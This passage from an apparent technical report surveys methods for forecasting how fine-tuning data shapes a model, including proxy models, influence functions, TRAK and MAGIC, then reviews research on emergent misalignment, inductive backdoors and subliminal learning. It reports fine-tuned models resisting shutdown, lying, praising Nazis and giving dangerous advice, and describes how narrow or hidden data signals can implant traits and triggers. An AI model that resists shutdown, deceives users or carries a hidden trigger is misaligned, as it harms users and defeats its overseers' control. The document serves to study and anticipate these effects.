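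The main limitation for the hospital team is that the constants apply to only one task and dataset. A law fitted to nine of the team's datasets can't forecast results on the tenth, because the formula doesn't describe what the examples contain. *A Scaling Law for Token Efficiency in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that results depended on how a subset was chosen as well as on its total number of tokens. The team would have to train on several subsets of the tenth dataset to fit a law for it. They could then use the law to estimate how much the rest of that dataset, or more data of the same kind, would add.

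### Averaging models to imitate a mixture

Suppose the team wants to combine four of its ten datasets in a single run. There are 210 possible combinations, too many even for small proxies. Tao, Vinken and colleagues (2025), in *Merge to Mix*, fine-tune the target model once on each dataset and then average the parameters of the resulting models:

θ̃ = (1/k) Σ θ_i

Here θ_i stands for the parameters of the model tuned on dataset i, and k is the number of datasets in the mixture. The team would need ten training runs. It could then evaluate each of the 210 combinations by averaging the parameters of the corresponding models and testing the result.

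Averaging the parameter changes from training on each dataset separately can approximate training on the mixture if those changes are very small, because each dataset's gradients then stay nearly constant. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026), which uses model merging to choose pre-training mixtures, states the same condition. When the changes are large, the average may approximate joint training poorly.

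Tao and colleagues checked the method by also fine-tuning on every mixture, using seven candidate datasets for each image task and six for the language tasks. The correlation between the averaged model's accuracy and that of the model trained on the mixture was 0.78 for images and 0.57 for language. For the cosine similarity of embeddings, it was only 0.19 and 0.17. These figures leave out single datasets, where the two models are identical. The table gives the average score after real training on the mixture that each method chose:

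| How the mixture was chosen | Image tasks | Language tasks |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.417 | 0.395 |
| All datasets | 0.482 | 0.403 |
| Embedding similarity (best of six versions) | 0.483 | 0.394 |
| Averaged models | 0.524 | 0.489 |
| Training on every mixture | 0.568 | 0.512 |

The results varied by task. On mathematics in Japanese, the chosen mixture scored 0.386, against 0.140 for all datasets together. On translation it scored 0.176, slightly below a random choice. On four of the eight image tasks, every mixture made the model worse than it was before fine-tuning, so it would have been better not to train. The averaged models degraded less, so their scores can overestimate how well a model trained on a mixture will perform, even when they rank the mixtures well.

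### Abilities the proxy model lacks

A proxy model fails when it can't do the task at all. If a small model solves almost no problems after training on any of the ten datasets, the differences between its scores are mostly noise. Magnusson and colleagues found this on two programming tests and two mathematics tests, where the accuracy of small models was almost useless for predicting which dataset would be best for a 1-billion-parameter model.

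A more sensitive measurement can sometimes help. The probability that a model gives to the correct answer can rise long before the model produces that answer. Measuring this probability instead of counting correct answers raised the share of correctly ordered pairs to about 80% for programming but left it near chance for mathematics. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) searches for the measurement on a small model (say, 1 billion parameters) that best tracks the score of a much larger one (say, 32 billion).

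Merging and scaling laws fitted to the target model avoid this problem because they use the target model itself, but they need at least some full-size training.

### Does behaviour carry over between sizes?

Some side effects of fine-tuning appear in models of many sizes. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated search to create 6,575 small datasets that each gave a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model an unwanted or odd behaviour, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed. They then fine-tuned five other models on every dataset. For 72% of the datasets, all five models showed the behaviour significantly more often than before fine-tuning. For 82%, the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, did.

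The share varied with the behaviour, from 55% for encouraging drunk driving to 85% for writing as if in the nineteenth century. It was also lower for effects that were harder to foresee. Of the effects that three language models had all predicted from the data, 84% carried over to all five models, compared with 53% of those that none had predicted. Some of the failures may be seed noise, since Ye and colleagues found that some datasets did not reproduce their effect when the same model was trained on them again. Some of the successes may also come from fine-tuning in general rather than from the particular dataset. Ye and colleagues examined 64 datasets closely, and 67% of them increased resistance to shutdown, whatever behaviour the search had aimed for. The comparison with the untuned model can't separate these two causes.

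Every dataset in the collection had already affected the small model, so these results show how often a problem in the small model also appears in a larger one, but not how often a larger model has a problem that the small one doesn't.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found many cases where a smaller model did not show the emergent misalignment seen in a larger one. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They trained GPT-4o and 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters on insecure code, and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, were more misaligned than their secure-code copies with both random seeds. On a ten-point scale, the difference was 3.74 points for the largest model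 and close to zero for the smallest. A team that had tested the insecure-code dataset on an 8-billion-parameter proxy would have concluded that it was safe.

The correlation between model size and the severity of misalignment was 0.67 for models fine-tuned on code. The models also differed in family and training, and three more of them showed the effect with only one of two seeds, so size doesn't fully explain the differences. For reckless medical advice, the correlation was 0.90, but all 12 models became misaligned. A small proxy would have detected the misalignment and underestimated its severity. The medical data directly teaches models to disregard people's safety, which the test also measures, so this misalignment may require less generalization than misalignment from code.

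Small models can also raise false alarms. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight models on 13 fine-tuning datasets and notes that a loss of capability can look like a change in values. Gemma-3-4B lost nearly 6 percentage points of capability on average and Ministral-3-14B lost nearly 7, while the other six models changed by no more than 1.7 points. A proxy that has got worse at answering questions may give harmful answers for that reason alone, so a team should measure its capability as well as its behaviour.

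Even if the amount of misbehaviour differs between models, the way it spreads may be more stable. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on unsafe or flattering answers in one domain, such as medicine, and measured the same behaviour in others. The two rates followed roughly one line across models and most training settings:

Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

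p_in is the rate in the training domain, p_out is the rate in another domain, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With α = −0.5 and β = 0.5, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would give them to 31% of questions in the other domain. At 84%, the forecast would be 50%.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested this on new models by fitting the line to four models and predicting the fifth. The median R² was 0.94 for flattery and 0.67 for unsafe answers. OLMo was an exception for one pair of domains, with a slope of 0.16 compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models. The slope for unsafe answers also fell when training changed only the last few layers, so the proxy and target runs should train the same parts of the model.

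The hospital team could use smaller models to fit such a line, but it would still need p_in for the target model, which it can measure only after at least some training. The five models also had 7 to 14 billion parameters, well below the size at which Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent effects from insecure code.

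## Can the effect of each training example be added up?

A proxy run or a merged model tests each dataset as a whole. Other methods score each training example by how much it helps or harms a particular output, then add up the scores to forecast the effect of a dataset. If effects do add up, the hospital team could score its examples once and compare thousands of possible selections with simple arithmetic.

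### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, estimated such scores from real training runs. They trained image classifiers on many random subsets of one dataset, measured each classifier's output on a chosen test image, and fitted a linear formula to the results:

g(S′) = θ₀ + Σ_{i∈S′} θ_i

S′ is a subset of the training data, θ_i is the score of example i, and θ₀ is a constant. The fitted formula, called a datamodel, takes a list of examples and estimates the output of a model trained on them, without training that model.

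Suppose a dataset has only three examples, A, B and C. The output is the model's margin on a test question, which is the score it gives the right answer minus its highest score for a wrong one. A team trains on four subsets to fit the formula and on three more to test it:

| Training examples | Actual margin | Formula's value | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 4 | Fitting |
| B | 3.0 | 3 | Fitting |
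| C | 0.0 | 0 | Fitting |
| A and B | 6.0 | 6 | Fitting |
| A and C | 3.2 | 3 | Testing |
| B and C | 1.7 | 2 | Testing |
| A, B and C | 4.4 | 5 | Testing |

The first four runs give θ₀ = 1, θ_A = 3, θ_B = 2 and θ_C = −1, so C is harmful. The forecast for training on all three is 1 + 3 + 2 − 1 = 5.

With thousands of examples and noisy runs, an exact fit is neither possible nor desirable. Ilyas and colleagues chose the scores that minimize

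(1/m) Σ_j ( g(S_j) − f(S_j) )² + λ Σ_i |θ_i|

where f(S_j) is the actual output after training on subset S_j and m is the number of runs. The second term pushes most scores to zero, because a given output probably depends on only a few examples. This matters a great deal. Without the second term, 300,000 runs gave worse forecasts than 10,000 runs with it.

In their main experiment, they trained 300,000 models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 small training photographs. On held-out subsets, the forecast margins had a correlation above 0.99 with the actual margins, averaged over 100 models per subset to reduce noise from random seeds. Part of this correlation comes from some test images being easier than others, but the forecasts also followed the actual margins for individual images.

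Datamodels also made accurate forecasts when the removed examples were not random. Ilyas and colleagues removed between 10 and 1,280 training images that various methods had identified as important for a given test image. The rank correlation between the forecast and actual effects was 0.98. For about a fifth of the test images they studied, removing fewer than 40 particular training images was enough to make the models misclassify the test image.

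Each of these models took 17 seconds to train, so 300,000 runs took about 59 days of GPU time. With one-hour fine-tuning runs, the same experiment would take 34 years on one GPU. The formula also ignores the content of the examples, so it can't forecast the effect of an example from outside the original collection. The hospital team could instead treat each of its ten datasets as a single unit. The formula would then have only eleven numbers, and the team would need at least eleven runs on different combinations, plus more to average out seed noise.

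### The linear datamodeling score

The usual test of these methods comes from Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*. For a given test example, the tester trains models on m random subsets and compares their outputs with the sums of the scores:

LDS = ρ( {f(S_j)}, {Σ_{i∈S_j} τ_i} )

Here τ_i is the method's score for training example i, and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation across the subsets. A method's linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the average of ρ over many test examples. In the three-example case, the forecasts of 3, 2 and 5 are in the same order as the actual margins of 3.2, 1.7 and 4.4, so the LDS is 1, even though one forecast is off by 0.6.

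The LDS depends on how much data the tester removes. Park and colleagues removed half the data and averaged five models per subset, while later papers often remove only 1% and keep the seed fixed, so scores from different papers are hard to compare. Random subsets also tend to have similar proportions of each kind of example, so a high LDS doesn't guarantee a good forecast of the effect of dropping one kind entirely.

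### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, calculate a score from one finished model, using a technique from statistics. Let θ̂ be the parameters that minimize the average loss over n training examples. Now give one example z a small extra weight ε. At the new minimum θ̂_ε, the gradient of the total is zero:

(1/n) Σ_i ∇L(z_i, θ̂_ε) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂_ε) = 0

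At the old minimum, the first term was zero by itself. When the parameters move by a small amount Δθ, it changes by about HΔθ. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, and it describes how steeply the loss curves in each direction. So HΔθ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0, which gives

Δθ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Multiplying this movement by the gradient of the loss on a test example gives the forecast:

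ΔL_test ≈ −ε ∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Removing an example from the training data corresponds to ε = −1/n, and adding one corresponds to ε = 1/n. The example's gradient determines the direction in which it pulls the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts that pull into a parameter change, which is larger in directions where the training loss curves less.

In a model with a single parameter θ, adding up the scores gives an accurate forecast for removing one training example but a far too low one for removing half of them. The loss on a training value z is ½(θ − z)², so training sets θ to the average of the training values. If 50 of these values are 1 and 50 are 9, θ is 5 and H is 1. For a test value of 6, the test gradient is 5 − 6 = −1, and the gradient for one of the nines is 5 − 9 = −4. The forecast increase in test loss from removing a single nine is (1/100) × (−1) × (−4) = 0.040,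 and the actual increase is 0.041. Adding up the scores for all 50 nines gives a forecast increase of 2.0, but removing them lowers θ to 1 and raises the test loss by 12.

The derivation assumes that the loss is smooth and strictly convex, shaped like a single bowl, and that training has reached the bottom. For a simple handwritten-digit classifier that meets these assumptions, Koh and Liang found that the forecasts closely matched the results of retraining without individual examples. Neural networks generally violate the assumptions, since their loss has many low points and training usually stops before reaching one. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) also objects that the formula uses only the final parameters, so it gives an example the same score whether the model saw it at the start of training or at the end.

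### Making the scores affordable

For a model with a billion parameters, H has 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store or invert. TRAK avoids this by treating the network as approximately linear near its final parameters. Each example's gradient then acts as a list of features in a much simpler model, a logistic regression, for which statisticians already have a good influence formula. TRAK compresses each gradient to a much shorter list φ with a random projection that roughly preserves the angles between gradients. The scores for a test example z are

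τ(z) = φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ Φᵀ Q

Φ contains the compressed gradients of all training examples, and the small matrix ΦᵀΦ replaces the Hessian. Q gives less weight to examples that the model already answers correctly with high confidence. Park and colleagues average this calculation over several models trained on different random subsets and set the weakest scores to zero. They report that TRAK matched the accuracy of datamodels with, on average, less than a hundredth of the compute.

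Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, adapted gradient scores to choosing data for fine-tuning. As with proxy models trained at a very low learning rate, an example z helps with a target example z′ if their gradients point the same way. LESS adds up this agreement over several epochs:

Inf(z, z′) = Σ_i η_i cos( ∇L(z′, θ_i), Γ(z, θ_i) )

θ_i is the model after epoch i, η_i is the average learning rate in that epoch, and Γ is the update that Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, would make for z. The cosine ignores the size of the gradients. Short answers tend to have larger gradients, so without this correction LESS would mostly select short answers. To save memory, it uses LoRA gradients compressed to 8,192 numbers.

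The models θ_i depend on the training data, which the team has not chosen yet. Xia and colleagues addressed this with a warm-up run of four epochs on a random 5% of the data. From about 270,000 general instruction examples, they selected the 5% that best matched a few examples of a target task. Training on this selection often gave better results than training on the full set.

The hospital team could use LESS with a handful of clinical questions as the target. It comes closest of the methods so far to a forecast made before a first run, because it needs only the warm-up. But it ranks examples without predicting the model's final score. It also rates each example separately, so ten copies of a useful example would all get the same high rating, although the tenth adds much less than the first.

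### Differentiating through the whole run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculate the influence of an example exactly, without assuming that training has reached a minimum. They give each example i a weight w_i in the loss, with 1 for included and 0 for left out. Training is a long chain of calculations that starts from these weights and ends in the test output f, so the chain rule gives the derivative of f with respect to every weight:

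∂f/∂w_i = Σ_t (∂f/∂s_{t+1}) · (∂s_{t+1}/∂w_i)

Here s_t is the state of the model and optimizer at step t, and the last factor includes only the direct effect of w_i at that step. The program works backwards from the final model, one step at a time, and recomputes earlier states as needed instead of storing them all. The forecast for removing a set of examples is the original output minus the sum of the derivatives for those examples.

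The one-parameter model from earlier starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each training value. If it trains on 4 and then 8, it moves to 2 and then to 5. The derivative of the final value is 1 for the first example and 3 for the second. Subtracting either derivative from 5 gives the exact result of removing that example alone, which is 4 without the first example and 2 without the second. Removing both leaves the model at 0, but subtracting both derivatives forecasts 5 − 1 − 3 = 1. If the model trains on 8 first, the derivative is 2 for 8 and 0 for 4, so an example's influence can depend on when the model trains on it.

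When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets from CIFAR-10, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For LoRA fine-tuning of the language model Gemma-2B, it scored 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. Part of this gap comes from the test, which fixes the seed and the order of the examples. MAGIC predicts what that particular run would have done with slightly different data, whereas methods such as TRAK aim to predict the average over many seeds.

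Each test output needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much compute as the training run. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, point out that one pass can also handle any weighted sum of outputs. The hospital team could therefore use a single pass to score every training example for its effect on the average test loss, but separate scores for each question would take far more passes. In a fine-tuning experiment with 500 test outputs, Yuxi Chen and colleagues reached an LDS of 0.39 with 50 passes, 0.55 with 100 and 0.995 with all 500.

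### Forecasting a change to a run

Influence functions, TRAK and MAGIC all require at least one finished run. They predict what would change if a team repeated that run with different data, so the hospital team can't use them to choose which of ten untried datasets to use first. After the first run, the team could use them to identify examples worth removing before the second. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) cautions that the examples that had the most influence in the past may not be the best ones to train on next.

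The scores may also apply only to the run that produced them. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on a mixture of web text and arithmetic. When they changed the seed, batch size or optimizer, the rank correlation between the old and new scores of the same blocks of text was at most 0.09. *Small edits, large models* (2026), which applies MAGIC to documents that may shape a model's values, also reports that the scores depend on the order of the documents. A team that plans to retrain with a new seed would have to average the scores over several runs.

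Long runs are another problem for MAGIC. In Lee and colleagues' 86-million-parameter model, the derivatives grew by about 0.4% to 0.5% at each step. After 30,518 steps, nearly half of the scores were too large for the computer to represent. Limiting their size gave usable numbers, but the LDS was only about 0.2, measured on just 12 subsets per seed. Over 100-step stretches in a larger model, the LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99. Many fine-tuning runs are short and start from a trained model, which makes the derivatives more stable, but a team should still check a few forecasts by retraining.

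### When the sum fails

Redundant examples are the simplest case. Suppose A and B teach the same fact, and the margin on a test question is 1 without either of them and 4 with one or both. Removing only A or only B changes nothing, so a method that scores single removals gives both a zero and forecasts that removing both will have no effect, when the margin would actually fall by 3. A datamodel fitted to all four combinations gives each a score of 1.5. It correctly forecasts the fall of 3 from removing both, but wrongly forecasts a fall of 1.5 from removing either one alone. No pair of fixed scores can get all three removals right. TRAK trains its models on random subsets partly to handle such duplicates better, since some subsets will contain only one of the copies.

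Examples can also depend on each other. If one example explains what a drug does and another uses its name in a diagnosis, the second may help only when the first is present. A formula could include a separate term for every pair, but 50,000 examples form 1.25 billion pairs.

The effects of large changes to the training data are hard to predict even without duplicates, as the example with 50 nines showed. In Yuxi Chen and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, MAGIC's LDS fell from 0.91 when they removed 1% of the data to 0.78 when they removed 5%. In their fine-tuning experiment, it stayed above 0.99 whether they removed 1% or 5%. That run used only 2,048 training examples and started from a pre-trained model, so the effects may have been closer to linear.

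A sum of scores can be far from the effect of removing a whole category, as Lee and colleagues' arithmetic data shows. Blocks of worked examples were more than twice as common among both the most helpful 5% and the most harmful 5% of blocks as in the data overall. Their average score was close to zero, so a simple sum would forecast little change from removing them all. But when Lee and colleagues removed them, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after removing the same amount of data at random. The forecast and the result are not exactly comparable, because the scores covered 100 steps and the removal lasted for eight epochs. The worked examples also had the same format as the test. Still, the hospital team faces this kind of decision when it leaves out an entire dataset.

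### Do high scores identify the right examples?

A high LDS shows that the sums are accurate, but not whether the highest-scoring examples contain what the model learned. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this by training one model with the sentences containing a chosen grammatical construction or fact, and another without them. For test items that only the first model got right, they checked whether influence scores picked out the withheld sentences as the most important.

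In one comparison on small GPT-2-style models, three approximations of influence functions all had some success, but the results varied widely. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring training sentences contained the same construction. The figure was at most 30% for reflexives such as "himself" and at most 35% for facts. An ordinary keyword search found the reflexives every time. K-FAC, which approximates the Hessian most closely, was the most consistent of the three.

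Some apparent misses may be real influences. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". Sindlinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Dai and colleagues in which removing high-scoring sentences of this indirect kind lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. For facts, 66% of the top sentences in the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France.

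Facts were also hard to remove. Leaving out the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on facts by only 3 to 4 percentage points, which suggests that models can often infer the facts from other text. If a hospital deletes every example stating an outdated treatment, the model may still recommend it.

The experiment covered pre-training with a single seed and did not include MAGIC, so the exact percentages may not apply to fine-tuning. But it is a reason not to treat a list of high-scoring examples as an explanation of what a model has learned.

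### Choosing data to produce an internal structure

The output in these methods is usually the loss on a test example. Other forecasts work with the concepts that preference data rewards, or with structures inside the model. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, measure how strongly such structures respond to small changes in the training data, and then work backwards from a desired structure to the data that should produce it:

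dμ = χ dh, so dh = χ⁺ dμ_target

dh is a change in the weights of different kinds of training data, dμ is the resulting change in measurements of the model's internal structure, and χ contains the measured sensitivities. The pseudoinverse χ⁺ gives the smallest change in the data that should produce the target. With one kind of data and one structure, this is simple division. If 1% more weight raises the measurement by 0.2, a desired rise of 0.6 calls for 3% more.

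Wang and Murfet first tried this on the induction circuit, a group of components that helps a language model continue a phrase that appeared earlier in the text. In a model with 3 million parameters, they changed the weight of the words that their sensitivities linked to the circuit. Giving those words zero weight almost entirely prevented the circuit from forming, and giving them four times the usual weight made it form earlier and more strongly.

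Their second experiment is closer to forecasting behaviour. They trained models to judge whether sequences of brackets are correctly nested, using data that fits two different rules. A model can learn the real rule, or it can simply check that the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal. Both rules give perfect accuracy on the training data, but only the real rule rejects a sequence such as "))((". Wang and Murfet used the sensitivities to find training sequences that should favour one rule over the other, and trained 100 new models on each version of the data:

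| Training data | Average accuracy on sequences that separate the rules |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| Extra sequences meant to favour counting | 0.4% |
| Extra sequences meant to favour nesting | 49.7% |

Both changes moved the models in the intended direction, even though both rules classify the added sequences identically. A forecast based on training accuracy could not have detected the difference.

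The reasoning behind the second change was partly wrong, however. Wang and Murfet measured a solution's complexity by how little its parameters can vary before the loss rises, and they expected the added sequences to make the counting solution more complex. Instead, the complexity of both solutions fell, and the nesting solution's fell more. They suggest that the change in the data was too large for a linear approximation. To find the sequences, they also needed fully trained models that had learned each rule. A hospital team would therefore need examples of both the good and the bad behaviour in trained models before it could use this method to choose its data.

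## Why do datasets teach behaviour that readers do not expect?

The hospital team could read every example in its ten datasets before training, and might find factual errors or answers in the wrong format. But a dataset can also teach behaviour that none of its examples contain. These side effects are a large part of why behaviour is harder to forecast than a score.

### Insecure code and bad advice

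Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 by fine-tuning models on answers to 6,000 requests for Python code. Every answer contained a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. The fine-tuned models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*.

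In the original study, training on secure code did not have this effect, so coding data in general was not the cause. Another control kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that users asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as a lesson on security. Models trained on this version behaved normally on the same test questions. The answers were identical in both datasets, so the difference must come from the intention that the requests imply. Giving flawed code to an unsuspecting user suggests malice, while giving it to a teacher who asked for it suggests helpfulness. A forecaster that looked only at the answers would have to predict the same outcome for both datasets.

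In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) found that the two versions also produce different gradients. In a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, gradients from the same dataset often pointed in similar directions, while gradients from different datasets were often at right angles or partly opposed. This shows that the request changes what the model learns from an answer, but the comparison may exaggerate the size of the change because Giordani first subtracted the average gradient. For example, the gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1) point in almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.98, but subtracting their average, (10, 0), makes them exact opposites.

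Training on bad advice has a similar effect to training on insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with both correct and incorrect answers. Training on the incorrect answers in any one field caused broad misalignment, but training on the correct answers did not. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

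Training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong ones. The scoring may explain part of this gap, because it treated absurd answers as incoherent and models trained on obvious errors gave more of them. Even so, the result matters to the hospital team because a reviewer could easily miss a subtle medical error or expect it only to lower the model's accuracy.

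Researchers have proposed several competing explanations. Miles Wang and colleagues argue that training strengthens a "toxic persona" that the model already contains. They got a similar effect from reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers, even though a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example. Giordani argues that fine-tuning erodes earlier safety training. However, a version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary version when trained on the same bad advice, so erosion can't be the whole explanation.

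Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, see emergent misalignment as ordinary generalization, strongest on prompts that the original model represents similarly to the training data. This suggests that activations could help forecast it. They also tested the effect of format by rewriting advice as code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. The misalignment rate was on average 52.5% lower for the code versions. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment spreads more easily between subjects than between types of task, such as tutoring and critique.

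### Misalignment that standard tests miss

A real dataset is more likely to contain some bad examples than to consist entirely of them. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and then asked the eight standard questions for emergent misalignment. They also repeated the questions with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, which resembles the coding data. The table gives the share of misaligned answers:

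| Model | Insecure code in the training data | Standard questions | Answer as a Python string |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

A forecast of "no misalignment" would look nearly perfect on the standard questions and fail badly on the others. Later training on good data can also remove misalignment on some prompts but leave it on others. Miles Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment on their test, but Dubiński and colleagues still found it on code-like prompts after training on 10,000 helpful conversations. GPT-4.1 trained on the educational version of the insecure code also misbehaved when the test prompts resembled its training prompts. Stating an educational purpose therefore limits where the misalignment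 appears but does not fully prevent it.

A single rate can also hide which behaviours have changed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* measured eight behaviours, including deception, flattery and discrimination, and expressed each increase as a share of the largest possible increase. Among pairs of tuned models with the same rate on the standard questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Tuning on insecure code produced an average rate of zero on the standard questions but raised discrimination by 0.18.

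The target model matters as well. Averaged over all behaviours and 13 datasets, the increase ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relationship to model size. Some of this range may have other causes, since Ministral also lost capability and LoRA may have had little effect on Qwen3.8-27B because of its unusual architecture.

Even harmless examples can change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola et al., 2025) describes narrow datasets that change behaviour far outside their subject. For instance, facts that are innocuous one by one can together imply a persona, which the model then adopts. A reviewer who checked the examples one at a time could reasonably approve all of them. In an inductive backdoor, the change appears only in response to a trigger, and the model learns both the trigger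 and the behaviour by generalizing from the data instead of memorizing them.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an even less visible effect, which they called subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that told it, for example, to love owls. The teacher then continued sequences of random-looking numbers, and a program discarded any response that contained anything except numbers and separators. The researchers fine-tuned a "student", another copy of the same model, on the remaining sequences without the system prompt. The student became much more likely to name owls as its favourite animal. Misaligned behaviour can pass from teacher to student in the same way.

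*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and 10,000 sequences from each teacher. With a teacher that loved wolves, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at the best LoRA rank. The effect also depended on the system prompt. Students trained with one that began "You are ChatGPT" mentioned wolves in up to 97.9% of answers when the test used the same prompt, but in about 1% when it used Qwen's usual one.

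The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, so Nief and colleagues call it an artifact of LoRA. But later experiments that tuned the learning rate and used up to a million examples also produced it with full fine-tuning.

The signal does not seem to be a hidden message in the ordinary sense. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers within the responses destroys it. The signal also usually does not transfer between different base models, although it sometimes does when the teacher answers a broad range of questions instead of only continuing number sequences.

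### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why the two models usually need to match. Suppose the teacher's parameters are θ₀ + εΔ, where θ₀ is the shared starting point, Δ is the direction of the change that gave the teacher its trait, and ε is small. The student starts at θ₀ and takes one small gradient step δ towards matching the teacher's outputs. If the loss is half the squared error, then approximately

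δ · Δ = ηε‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

Here η is the learning rate and J describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the parameters. The right-hand side contains a square, so it can't be negative. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction whenever the teacher's change affected those outputs at all, whatever the training inputs are about.

Suppose a toy model has two parameters, a and b, both starting at 0. Its number output is a + b, and its liking for owls is a. Making the teacher like owls raises a to 1, which also raises its number output to 1. A student trained only to output 1 raises both parameters to 0.5, so its liking for owls rises to 0.5. If the student were a different model whose number output is b − a, it would match the same output with a = −0.5 and b = 0.5, so it would like owls less than before.

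Small image classifiers can show the same effect. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a teacher model that learns to recognize handwritten digits but also has extra outputs that play no part in this training. A student model starts from the same initial parameters and learns only to copy the extra outputs on images of random noise, but it can still gain some ability to recognize digits.

The theorem covers only one step of training. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) found that in this kind of experiment, the student's gradients kept pointing weakly in the teacher's direction throughout training, which helped the student learn the digits.

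The theorem explains less about language models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found the effect with the Adam optimizer but not with plain gradient descent, the kind of step the theorem assumes. The theorem also doesn't directly apply when a teacher gets its trait from a system prompt, because the prompt leaves the teacher's parameters unchanged.

Nobody could forecast the effect from the text alone, because it depends on the base model. Fine-tuning on the same file of numbers can give one model a preference for owls and leave another unchanged, so a reader who saw only the file would have to make the same forecast for both.

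A forecaster with access to the model can do better. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) searched for the system prompt that made the number data most probable under the original model. Their method identified the teacher's favourite animal in 18 of 20 attempts. A language model that proposed prompts after seeing examples and the scores of earlier proposals never identified it. However, their method also identified the animal from datasets that did not change the student's preference, so finding the trait in the data is not enough to predict that the student will acquire it.

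### Small tendencies that add up

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer a theory that also covers teachers with a system prompt. It starts from a regularity in the probabilities that language models give to their responses:

log P(r | p, s) ≈ ⟨φ(s), ψ(p, r)⟩

P(r | p, s) is the probability of response r to prompt p under system prompt s. φ(s) and ψ(p, r) are each lists of about 10,000 numbers, and the angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The log-probability is therefore nearly linear in φ(s), which describes the system prompt. Syla and Li (2026) write in lecture notes on the theory that untrained networks lack this structure and that it emerges during pre-training.

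A system prompt can represent a behaviour, such as loving owls. How strongly a training example favours that behaviour is then

log P(r | p, s) − log P(r | p) ≈ ⟨φ(s) − φ(∅), ψ(p, r)⟩

where ∅ means no system prompt. Aden-Ali and colleagues assume that fine-tuning barely changes ψ and mainly moves φ(∅) in a direction set by the sum of the examples' ψ values. If that sum favours the behaviour, the tuned model acts somewhat as if it had the system prompt, even if each example favours it only slightly.

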